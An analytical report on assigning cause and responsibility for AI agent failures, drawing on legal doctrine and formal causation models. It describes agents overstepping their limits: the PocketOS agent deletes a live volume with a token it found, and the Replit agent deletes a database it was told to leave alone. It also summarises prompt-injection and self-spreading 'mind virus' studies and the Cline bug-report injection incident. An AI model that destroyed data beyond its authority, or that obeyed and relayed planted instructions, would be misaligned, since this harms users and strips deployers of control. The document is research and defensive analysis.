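| User input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs, such as retrieved documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinating agent | 28% | 3.4% |

The added defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, a filter on text entering and leaving each agent, tools limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual messages. Signed messages alone cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, but made no difference to attacks arriving through tools. Paul and Nandy explain that an attacker cannot forge a signature by planting text. But a genuine agent that had already absorbed the text could presumably still sign its own messages, so this result may not hold against every attack.

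The paper reports an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, although its figures for the separate routes average about 3.2%. The study's design affects the rates more than this discrepancy does. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which were already old, and the paper gives the highest rate among the three for each route. The rates may therefore be higher than a typical current system's. But the study used a fixed set of attack texts, and a real attacker who keeps adapting might succeed more often.

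In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that leads each agent to pass it on, using an automated search to find texts that spread well. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and one had standing instructions to spread a cause. The causes ranged from harmless ones, such as whale conservation, to dangerous ones, such as the dominance of AI over humans. The researchers counted an agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the cause.

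The harmless causes generally spread more easily. The AI-dominance text spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some infected Gemini agents wrote code to help the text persist. An agent tried to send a command to the surrounding cloud service in only one trial in 20. The text spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass it to the rest.

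A second experiment followed the text along a chain. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. An infected agent that passes the text on with probability *p* at each meeting and meets *n* uninfected agents infects *p* × *n* of them on average. The number of infected agents grows when *p* × *n* is greater than 1, so each must meet more than 1/*p* uninfected agents. When the text told agents to carry out an action, agents that had it in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for it to spread. Agents that had it only in an ordinary file passed it on in 17% of meetings and would need six each. Most failures to pass it on from an ordinary file occurred because the agent never mentioned the text in its next session.

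The actions ranged from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting files from a user's home directory. The researchers obtained texts that spread four such actions on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their main search found no text that worked for deleting files, so they used a different method for that. They also tried to evolve a text for stealing secrets. It had some success on Gemini but failed on Haiku in repeated trials.

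Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for texts that could overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. Using a stronger model helped less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku 4.5, even though it had resisted the AI-dominance text in the coding team.

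Paul and Nandy found that four of their six agents remained vulnerable even when instructed to resist. The two results are compatible, because an instruction to copy a text is recognisable and a warning can describe it, while an ordinary planted instruction may look just like a legitimate request. *Mind Viruses* also used newer models, which may explain some of the difference.

Laboratory chains are also easier to infect than real networks. Agents with work to do often got sidetracked and didn't pass the text on. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, their search found no text that spread through posts alone, because other content diluted the message and agents were more suspicious of posts. They got moderate spread only by adding a conventional malicious script. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such text but no evidence that any had been very successful.

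### The Cline release of February 2026

An incident in February 2026 linked three agent products. The company Cline develops its coding agent, also called Cline, publicly on GitHub, where anyone can file a bug report. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added an automated workflow on 21 December 2025 in which Claude read each new report. Claude could run commands in this workflow, so a stranger could put instructions for Claude in a report's title and through them reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

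The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also started replacing the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install Cline's command-line tool. The exposed token still worked. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

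The actual harm was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data. People had an agent on their machines that they had not asked for, but someone with the same token could have published something much worse. Cline has since removed the automated reading of bug reports and stopped using long-lived tokens for npm.

The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but doesn't explicitly say that this attacker obtained it that way. A newsletter article, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, says the attacker found Khan's demonstration before Khan had chosen to publish it and used the injection to steal Cline's credentials. In a statement archived under the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan says he tested the weakness on a copy of Cline's project, not on the project itself. The database describes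 the attacker as unknown and the use of prompt injection as reported.

In this case, the planted text reached one agent, the bug-report reader, and did not copy itself. Its effects then spread through stolen credentials and an ordinary software update to users of a second product, where the update installed a third. Because only the effects had spread, a search of the last agent for malicious text would have found nothing.

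### When the parties are strangers

Spreading makes each of the four questions about a harm harder to answer. The cause is harder to establish because the text that reaches the last agent may differ from what its author wrote. In the chain experiments, many ideological messages kept spreading while their content changed. One began as praise for the American technology industry and ended as a note about the Linux operating system. If a late version did damage, investigators would have to work out how much of the damage came from the author and how much from the agents along the way.

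Authority is also harder to trace. Each agent uses access that its own deployer gave it, but for someone else's purposes, which is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. Chris had given Ash the power to remove people from the Discord server, but he had not agreed to let Negev decide whom to remove. If Jarvis had also adopted the constitution, Jarvis's owner would have been one step further away, with no dealings with Negev.

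Moral responsibility depends partly on what each party could have foreseen. The deployer of the first agent may have ignored a specific warning, as Cline did for more than five weeks, while the deployer of the last agent may have had no reason to know that the first one existed. Still, if a short warning in an agent's standing instructions works as well in practice as it did in the chain experiments, a deployer who leaves it out when connecting the agent to strangers' agents will be hard to excuse.

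Strangers usually have no contract that settles in advance who bears a loss, and a court may have to decide whether the attack is an intervening act that relieves the deployers of liability. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. In an open environment, someone who suffers a loss may be able to identify only the nearest deployer, unless somebody recorded where the text came from. Users who found OpenClaw on their computers knew that it had come with Cline's software, but Cline's post-mortem does not name the person who put it there.

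## What counts as a cause when many things had to go wrong

Most of the harms described so far needed several things to go wrong, so "What caused it?" has more than one true answer. An investigator wants to know whether a particular token helped to cause a particular outage, not whether tokens with too many permissions cause accidents in general. Philosophers call causation between particular events actual causality, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern writes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) that it has been notoriously hard to define. The main definitions agree about simple chains such as the PocketOS deletion. They disagree when two events could each have done the damage alone, which can easily happen when several agents work on the same system.

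### The but-for test applied to PocketOS

An event is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. CALI's *Negligence*, part of a casebook for law students, calls this the primary test of factual causation.

The test needs a definite outcome. "PocketOS lost its data for good" never happened, so it has no causes. "The agent deleted the volume" did happen, but the lack of a backup played no part in it. What hurt the rental companies was that they could not see their bookings on Saturday morning, so let the outcome be that the data was unavailable then. A simplified model of the case is:

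**Data unavailable** = agent chose deletion AND token was readable AND token was over-powered AND deletion was immediate AND no separate recent backup was at hand

Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the outcome. If the agent had stopped to ask about the credential mismatch, it would not have deleted anything. Without a readable token, it could not have sent a valid request. If the token had only allowed it to manage web addresses, it could not have deleted the storage. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so he could have cancelled it if Railway had applied the 48-hour delay it already used on its website. PocketOS could have restored its data on Friday night if it had kept a copy from that week on another service.

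All five conditions are therefore but-for causes, and the test gives no reason to prefer one over another. Crane can correctly point to the immediate deletion as a cause, and Railway to the agent's choice. The list could also be much longer, since the outage would not have happened if Crane had never used a coding agent or if nobody had founded Railway.

Lawyers sometimes exploit the fact that a harm has several causes. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, the legal scholar Richard Wright (2001) discusses a California case about a child who drowned. The defendants' negligence was a but-for cause of the death, but so was the child's inability to swim, and the defence lawyer argued that this inability defeated the claim. The argument treats "a cause" as if it meant "the only cause". Wright points out that people ordinarily use "cause" both for anything that contributed and for whichever contribution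 seems most important to them at the time.

Wright also recommends testing the faulty aspect of what someone did, not their conduct as a whole. For Railway, this means asking whether the outage would have happened if the API had delayed deletions, not whether it would have happened without an API. For PocketOS, the token's power to delete storage was a but-for cause, but Crane's choice of the widest type of token may not have been, since a narrower token might have allowed the same deletion. If so, the fault lay in storing the token where the agent could read it, or in the range of tokens Railway offered.

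The model also assumes that changing one condition leaves the others unchanged, which may be false. An agent that failed to find this token might have found another, or asked Crane for one and received it. Because a language model can produce different outputs from the same starting point, an investigator can often say only that the harm would probably not have happened without that condition.

### Two commands, either of them enough

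Suppose two clean-up agents, working for different teams, each send a valid command to delete the same volume at the same moment. If the first agent had done nothing, the second would have deleted the data, and vice versa. So neither command is a but-for cause of the deletion, although there is nothing else to blame it on. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Now suppose the second command arrives a minute after the first, when the data is already gone. The first command did all the damage, but it still fails the but-for test, because without it the second would have deleted the data anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, and their standard example has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise.

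An investigator could try to make the test work by describing the outcome more exactly, for example as the data being gone at 3.00 rather than at 3.01. This works for the late command but not for the simultaneous ones. It is also artificial when the harm is what customers could not do the next morning.

Agents could produce both patterns without unusual bad luck. A deployer may run several copies of an agent with the same instructions, or several agents that share a folder may read the same planted text.

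### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

A legal test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", handles the simultaneous commands. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the test, and Wright (1985) developed and named it in *Causation in Tort Law*. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of existing conditions that together were enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's account the most successful and influential recent work on the subject, though they dispute parts of it.

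For the simultaneous commands, one sufficient set contains the first command, a valid credential and the lack of any delay. The rest of the set is not sufficient without the first command, so that command is a cause. The second command is also a cause, by the same reasoning applied to a different set. The PocketOS model has only one sufficient set, which contains all five conditions, so the NESS test gives the same result as the but-for test.

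The late command is a harder case, because a delete command with a valid credential looks sufficient for the data to be gone, even if the data had already gone when it arrived. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes this objection with one of Wright's own examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poison and the drinking are already enough to guarantee her death, because either the poison kills her or something else has killed her first, so adding "she was alive" to the set of conditions doesn't make it any more sufficient.

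The dispute is about what "sufficient" means. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright defends a notion of causal sufficiency, as opposed to conditions that merely guarantee the result. On this reading, the late command is not sufficient, because the process from command to erasure was never completed. That seems right, but defining "cause" in terms of "causal sufficiency" uses part of the idea the definition is supposed to explain. An investigator would still need some other way to show which process was completed.

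### Holding the actual facts still

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, took a more mathematical approach. The investigator first writes a model made up of variables (such as whether a command arrived) and equations that calculate each variable from others. To work out what would have happened if something had been different, the investigator sets one variable to a new value, ignores its usual equation and recalculates everything that depends on it.

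Halpern published a modified version of their definition in 2015. An event is a cause of an outcome in a given model if three things are true:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep the values they actually had, changing the event prevents the outcome.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause.

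Every single but-for cause qualifies, because the set in the second condition can be empty. The definition differs from the but-for test when the investigator holds something still. The late delete command shows how this works, with the equations:

- First command erases the data = first command sent
- Second command erases the data = second command sent AND first did not erase the data
- Data gone = first erased it OR second erased it

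Both agents sent their commands, but the first command erased the data and the second erased nothing. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that the second command erased nothing and removes the first command, the data survives, so the first command is a cause. The second command is not a cause, because without it the first would still erase the data, whichever actual facts the investigator holds fixed. The definition gives this intuitive answer only because the model records which command erased the data. If the model included only the two commands and the loss, the definition would treat both commands the same way.

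Changing just one of the simultaneous commands would not save the data, so neither is a cause by itself. The pair is a cause, and each command is *part of* a cause. Earlier versions of the definition made each command a cause, because they let the investigator imagine that the other agent had sent nothing. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the new version, so the difference may be mostly one of vocabulary. An advantage of the new version is that it separates cases where both events were needed from cases where either would have been enough.

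Halpern's river example shows that whether something counts as a cause can depend on how much harm each party did and how much was needed. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 kilograms was enough, only the two companies together are a cause. If it took 80, A is a cause and B is not, because only A dumped enough to kill the fish alone. He notes that the law would typically still treat B as a contributor in that last case. The same problem would arise if several agents overloaded a mail server. The agent that sent the largest attachments might be the only cause, although all of them did the same kind of thing.

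*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) compared an earlier version of the definition with one based on the NESS test and found conditions under which the two always agree, so the choice of definition matters less than it might seem. In many agent incidents, investigators who disagree about causes will be using different models of what happened rather than different definitions.

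### Harm from things nobody did

Two of the five PocketOS conditions are omissions. Railway's API did not wait, and PocketOS did not keep a separate recent backup. In the mathematics, each omission is a variable like any other condition, with the value "no".

The but-for test counts far too many omissions as causes. The outage would not have happened if Railway's chief executive had called Crane that morning to warn him about the token, or if a hacker had made a backup of the database. Both omissions pass the test, but nobody would list them as causes.

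Halpern concluded that the equations alone cannot settle such cases, so he added information about what is normal. In the version he later developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, the investigator ignores alternatives that are less normal than what actually happened. Chief executives don't usually telephone customers about tokens, so the failure to do so doesn't count as a cause. The failure to keep a separate backup can still count, because businesses that depend on their data ordinarily keep one.

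"Normal" can mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. For Railway's API, the norm could be the delay before deletion on the company's own website or the immediate deletion that programmers' scripts relied on. A modeller who chooses either one takes a side in the dispute between Crane and Railway before doing any calculation.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event became a but-for cause. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

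Suppose a deployer has three agents review every risky command, and a command runs if at least two approve it. All three approve a disastrous deletion. No single approval was decisive, because the other two would have been enough. But if one reviewer had voted no, the vote would have been 2–1, and each remaining approval would have been decisive. Only one vote has to change to make another reviewer's approval decisive, so *k* is 1 and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

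If the vote had been 2–1, each of the two approvals would have been decisive, so *k* would be 0 and both approvers would have degree 1. The reviewer who voted no would have degree 0.

Each voter's degree of responsibility falls as the majority grows. With eleven reviewers and a unanimous vote, five others must switch before any one vote matters, so each reviewer has degree 1/6. Chockler and Halpern point out that this makes the degree useful for measuring how well a system tolerates faults, since the failure of a low-degree component would not bring the system down by itself. The degree works less well as a measure of blame, because a deployer could reduce it for every reviewer just by adding reviewers, even if they all approve everything.

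The number can also be misleading when the reviewers have something in common. If all three agents run on the same model and approve the command because of the same weakness in that model, correcting the weakness would have changed all three votes. The weakness has degree 1 even though each vote has only 1/2. An investigator who analyzes the votes but leaves out the shared model will miss the most important cause.

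Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses alternatives. One is 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which also gives 1/2 for the three reviewers but gives 1/32 instead of 1/6 for the eleven. Another gives some variables more weight than others, and a third counts how many different changes would make an event decisive. He cites some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original formula, and later evidence that people also consider the number of ways an event could have become decisive. No experiment can show which formula is correct for a court or an insurer, because they may want the number for different purposes.

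Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame that depends on what someone knew. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility over all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

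The degree of blame can be calculated from what the person believed or from what they should have believed. Crane says he did not know the token could delete storage, so his degree of blame for storing it is close to zero based on his own beliefs. It is higher based on the beliefs of a customer who knew what the token could do, but it could still be fairly low, because the average includes all the likely situations in which no agent misuses the token. The definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives someone had, both of which matter for moral responsibility, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge.

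### Shares that add up to one

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so an insurer who wants to divide a bill needs another method. The degrees for the three reviewers who approved unanimously add up to 1.5, and those for the five PocketOS conditions, which are 1 each, add up to 5.

Hu and colleagues offer a way to get shares. It starts from their measure of causal contribution, which as a formula is:

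**Contribution** = Pr(harm) − Pr(harm without the party's relevant decisions)

They set the contribution to zero for any party that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. They then make each party's share proportional to its remaining contribution, so that the shares add up to one.

In a hypothetical case like PocketOS, with invented numbers, a customer leaves a token where an agent can read it, and a cloud host deletes data without a delay. Given what both did, the harm was certain. Without the readable token, the harm could not have happened, so the customer's contribution is 1 − 0 = 1.0. With a delay, there would still have been a 20% chance that nobody noticed in time, so the host's contribution is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

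The contributions add up to 1.8 because most of the risk required both parties, and that part is counted once for each of them. Dividing each contribution by 1.8 gives the customer a share of 1.0/1.8 = 0.56 and the host a share of 0.8/1.8 = 0.44.

If someone now decides that the customer could not reasonably have foreseen the harm, the customer's share drops from 0.56 to zero, although no fact about the deletion has changed. The formulas do not determine who takes on that 0.56. Hu and colleagues allow for a residual share that falls on institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not. Proportionality fixes only the ratio between the remaining parties, so the host might keep its 0.44 and leave 0.56 to institutions, or it might take on the full 1.0. A court or regulator would have to choose.

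The measure also has the same weakness as the but-for test. When two agents send delete commands at the same time, and either command alone would cause the harm, removing one leaves the probability of harm at 1, so each agent's measured contribution is zero.

| Event | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Fall in probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five PocketOS conditions | Yes | 1 | 1.0 |
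| Each of two simultaneous delete commands | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| The first command, when a second arrives too late | No | 1 or 1/2, depending on the alternatives allowed | 0 |
| The late command | No | 0 | 0 |
| Each approval in a 3–0 vote | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each approval in a 2–1 vote | Yes | 1 | 1.0 |

If all contributions are zero, the rule that a foreseeable contributor must receive some share applies to no one, and all responsibility would fall to institutions. However, Hu and colleagues say that the comparison should hold other conditions fixed "where meaningful". An investigator could use this to find a nonzero contribution in the case of the late command by holding fixed that the late command erased nothing, as in Halpern's definition. This doesn't help with simultaneous commands or unanimous votes, where there is no such fact to hold fixed.

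Another problem with shares is that they depend on how the parties are counted. In the PocketOS model, every party controlled at least one essential condition. If the parties are PocketOS, Railway and a single company responsible for the agent, equal contributions give each of them a third. If Cursor and Anthropic are counted separately for the agent, each of the four parties gets a quarter, so PocketOS's share falls. Each party's degree of responsibility is 1 in both versions.

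The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Hu and colleagues call the contribution a "theoretical anchor" rather than something observed directly. In preliminary experiments, they trained monitors to predict from the early steps of a run whether an agent would fail. In web-browsing tasks, for example, the monitors gave a failure risk of 0.51 to runs where the agent had typed a badly aimed search, and the paper assigns some responsibility for this to the developer of the search skill. But the risk after a bad search doesn't show how much lower the risk would have been if the developer had done the job differently. Some of those tasks may have been hard enough to fail even with a better search.

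### How Audita grades a failure

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to groups of agents and robots. The system relies on a record in which every message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect the author intends.

Audita first checks whether each command had its intended effect and whether that effect led to the harm. This rules out a delete command that arrived after the data was gone, so the system doesn't have to compare it with the one that worked. Audita then searches for the smallest sets of commands and omissions whose removal would have prevented the outcome. In the simplest cases, the degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the set. Stopping a command approved 3–0 takes two changed votes, so each approver gets 1/2, as before. Before reporting a cause, Audita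 reruns the episode without it to confirm that the harm disappears or becomes less likely.

A party's degree of responsibility is the highest degree of any cause it took part in, and the degrees need not add up to one. Du and Chen describe each degree as responsibility for the whole outcome, not a share of it. They prove that Audita finds the same causes as the NESS test in models where adding a harmful command or removing a safeguard can never make the harm less likely. All their test scenarios and the PocketOS model meet this condition.

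Audita counts a party's failure to act as an omission only if the act was registered in advance as that party's duty, such as ordering a halt before a worker enters a robot's area. Its final report treats cause and breach of duty as separate findings. A party may have been a cause without breaching a duty, or may have breached one without affecting the outcome.

This separation protects against an attack that would defeat a purely causal test. An attacker can program one agent to send a harmful command whenever a second, innocent agent sends a routine message, which makes that message a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this and a related kind, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility was always 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had broken no duty.

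Du and Chen tested the system in several settings. In one setting, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. Du and Chen measured the total difference between the reported and true degrees, so lower scores are better.

| Method | Error on live agent failures |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
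| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each party's effect over every order of adding the parties | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to them | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, the true causes were a solver that made the mistake and an aggregator that should have caught it. A method that can name only one cause must get these wrong. This is a useful warning, but Du and Chen built the duty to catch mistakes into both the set-up and their definition of the true causes. That definition also explains why Audita does slightly better without the correct answers. Under it, a solver that followed its rules but still made a mistake is not at fault, and Audita sometimes blames such a solver when it has the answers.

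The largest test was CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. Du and Chen based its patterns on 42 public records of robot accidents, and calculated the right answers by rerunning each accident with changes. They ran 300 versions of each main pattern, including simultaneous causes, late commands and omissions. Audita made no errors, while the language-model judges had average errors of 0.30 to 0.34. In another 300 accidents, which were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one, but the judges named someone in every run even though the instructions listed "NONE" as a possible answer.

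The perfect score shows that the software applies the definition correctly when every command is recorded and the investigator can rerun events exactly. It does not show that the definition is right, or that Audita would work as well on a real incident. The judges were also fairly weak. The main one was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and a current model might be less likely to name a culprit.

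Du and Chen also used 184 existing traces that nobody could rerun, so most of Audita's methods no longer applied. A reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language-model judges. Audita's advantage therefore came from rerunning events. Someone investigating PocketOS from public sources could not rerun events because they don't have the full trace. Even if they had it, reruns would give only a probability, because a model on a company's servers may not give the same output twice.

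In practice, the method can also handle only a limited number of possible causes, because the time it needs roughly doubles with each additional event, from about one second for 8 events to about a minute for 14. It cannot deal with harm that builds up without happening at a particular moment, such as when an agent gradually makes its user's records less reliable.

### Which steps are facts

Wright insists that whether someone's conduct contributed to a harm is a question of fact, while how far their legal responsibility should extend is a question of values. Courts often merge the two questions, and the usual legal terms make them harder to separate. He cites a study of jury instructions in which nearly a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood "proximate cause", for example as "approximate cause", and a quarter thought "legal cause" meant the opposite of an illegal one. CALI is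 less sure about the distinction, and asks students to consider whether factual causation can really be separated from policy.

For agent failures, the line runs through the middle of the calculation.

| Step | In the PocketOS case | Fact or value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome | Data unavailable on Saturday, or still unavailable on Sunday | Judgement about which harm matters |
| Establish what happened | The agent sent a delete request with a token it had found | Fact |
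| Work out what would have happened otherwise | Whether Crane would have cancelled a delayed deletion | Fact, though often uncertain |
| Decide which omissions to include | Whether an API ought to delay deletions | Mostly a value judgement |
| Turn causes into numbers | Degree 1 for every party, or equal shares | Convention chosen for a purpose |
| Decide what was foreseeable | Whether Crane should have known what the token could do | Value judgement that depends on facts |

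Defining the harm differently can add new causes. Railway's chief executive says the recovery itself took about half an hour, so if the harm is that the data was still unavailable on Sunday morning, whatever delayed the recovery is a but-for cause. The delay is not a cause of the first hour of the outage.

Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model and considers this a strength of his approach. People who disagree about a cause have to say which variables and equations they would change, and others can then examine those choices. Crane and Railway could do this with the five-part formula. They would probably agree on most of it but differ about what a customer should expect from an API.

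When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding about who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. The figure depends on the standards they compared, but it shows that two auditors could agree on every cause and still find different parties culpable.

Hu and colleagues likewise admit that their framework needs value choices, because someone has to decide how much legal, ethical and other kinds of responsibility each count in the combined score. They want the parties to set and record those weights before deployment, so that others can challenge them. That would be fairer than choosing weights after a loss, when each party knows which choice would save it money. But it would not help people like the rental companies' customers, who had no part in the arrangement and would not know about the weights.

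## What the agent was authorised to do

The token in the PocketOS case let the agent delete storage, and nobody had asked it to. Both companies accept this, but they could still disagree about whether the agent was authorised. "Authorised" can mean that the agent had a working credential, that someone ordered the action, or that the person in charge agreed to it, and any one of these can be true without the others.

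### Permission, instruction and authority

Permission is what an agent's credentials technically let it do. An instruction is what someone told the agent to do or not to do. Authority is what the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, has allowed it to do. The difference between permission and authority predates AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people who hold power on someone else's behalf are allowed to use it for only some of the purposes they could.

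| Case | Permission | Instruction | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PocketOS agent deletes the volume | Yes, through a token it found | None to delete anything | No sign of any |
| The Replit agent deletes Lemkin's database | Yes | To change nothing | No, Lemkin had ruled it out |
| Ash removes people from the Discord server | Yes | Yes, from Negev, who did not own the agent | No, its owner had not agreed |
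| Hypothetical: an agent has a read-only credential when its principal asks it to clear out old files | No | Yes | Yes |

An instruction gives an agent authority only if the person giving it has that authority to pass on. Negev had no authority over Ash. Similarly, a programmer can't authorise an agent to delete a colleague's folder if the employer never let the programmer delete it.

Permission is easier to establish than instructions or authority, because an investigator can test what a credential does. Instructions should appear in the trace, if someone kept it. The investigator usually has to infer authority from what the principal said and did, including why they created a credential. Crane made the token to manage web addresses, and he did not give it to the agent for any purpose.

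### A rule about git and a storage volume

When Crane questioned the agent, it quoted a rule from its standing instructions against running destructive git commands. Git is a program that records versions of code, and some of its commands can permanently discard work. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API rather than with a git command, so on a literal reading it did not break this rule.

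The rule's purpose suggests that it should also cover deleting a company's live data. It presumably exists to stop an agent from destroying work that nobody can get back, and live data matters more to a company than a few versions of its code. But whoever wrote the rule named only git when they could have covered all destructive commands, so a reader might infer that other deletions were acceptable.

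This dispute matters less than it seems, because the lack of a prohibition is not consent. If it were, a deployer would have to list in advance everything an agent must not do. Silence can amount to consent, mainly when a reasonable person who disagreed would have spoken up. A programmer who watches an agent delete temporary files every day for a month and never objects has probably agreed to it. Crane had no chance to object, since nothing in his account suggests that he knew a deletion was coming.

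Turning off approval prompts is a harder case than silence, because the user has taken an action. It shows that the user doesn't want to confirm each command, but not that they would accept any command. Similarly, an employer who stops checking expense claims has not agreed to pay for employees' holidays.

### How agency law treats authority

Lawyers have long dealt with similar questions about people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the American common law on the subject. Lawyers call a person who acts for a principal an "agent", but this report uses "representative" to avoid confusion with software agents.

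A representative has **actual authority** if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. This authority is express when the principal has stated it and implied when it follows from the task or situation. Under the Restatement, it covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", so a person hired to fix failing tests could probably install a missing software package without asking.

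Some discretion is unavoidable. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months with an investment of $100,000. The user does not specify the website, the customers or the selling methods. Under the Restatement, a representative must interpret such an instruction reasonably, and in some circumstances must ask what the principal meant.

A human contractor at PocketOS who had not checked what the volume held, and who needed a token from an unrelated file to delete it, could not reasonably have believed that Crane wanted it deleted. The contractor could have reported the credential mismatch and waited. The strongest argument for implied authority is that the agent was working in staging, where developers often delete and recreate things. Deleting the volume might have been incidental to the task if it had held only test data, but the agent had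 not checked.

**Apparent authority** protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that a representative has authority. If a company appoints a sales manager but secretly forbids her to give discounts, a customer who doesn't know about the ban can usually hold the company to the discount she offers. *You're Only Liable Twice*, a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the same issue could arise under English law when an AI agent exceeds or misreads its instructions, and that principals may find apparent authority hard to disprove.

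Railway could argue on this basis that PocketOS, by creating an account-wide token, had told it to obey whoever presented that token. Abdelwahab calls this the "contract" that programmers' scripts have relied on. PocketOS could answer that Railway never made clear how much the token could do. The doctrine fits this case awkwardly because it depends on what an outsider believed. There is no sign that anyone at Railway saw the request before the server carried it out.

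A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call **ratification**. It gives the act the same legal effect as if the representative had been authorised from the start. If an agent upgrades a company's hosting plan without asking, and the company finds out but keeps using the larger plan for months, the company has probably ratified the purchase. Crane publicly denounced the deletion the next day, so he did not ratify it. Ratification also generally requires knowing the important facts, so a user who clicks "accept" on an agent's summary of its work has not ratified a deletion that the summary left out.

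### What carries over to software

The Restatement does not apply any of this directly to software. According to its commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that the commentary cites only one article in support. He uses agency law to analyse the problems of AI agents but does not directly examine whether courts should apply it to them.

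The scholars he surveys disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI agents. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects representatives to use discretion, and sometimes to act against their instructions, so unpredictable behaviour is no reason to exclude AI agents. Samir Chopra and Laurence White think the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Shawn Bayern thinks agency law would needlessly complicate the response to unexpected actions by algorithms.

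Simon Chesterman's objection is the most serious for cases like PocketOS. Under agency law, a principal is not liable for acts outside the representative's actual or apparent authority. The injured person can often sue a human representative instead, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be sued. If the deployer could avoid liability because the agent exceeded its authority, the injured person might have nobody to claim from. Agency law would then be least useful when an agent did something nobody wanted. Other areas of law may still make the deployer liable for unauthorised acts.

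The standard of reasonable interpretation applies fairly well to AI agents, with one change. For a human, the standard depends partly on what the person believed, but Kolt notes that finding out what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question. An investigator can avoid that question by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from the same text.

Developers can make the duty to ask a design requirement by building a harness that pauses before certain steps. They can also train a model to treat its user's goals as uncertain, which Kolt suggests would make it ask more often. But each question takes some of the user's time, and delegating a task is only worthwhile if it saves time overall.

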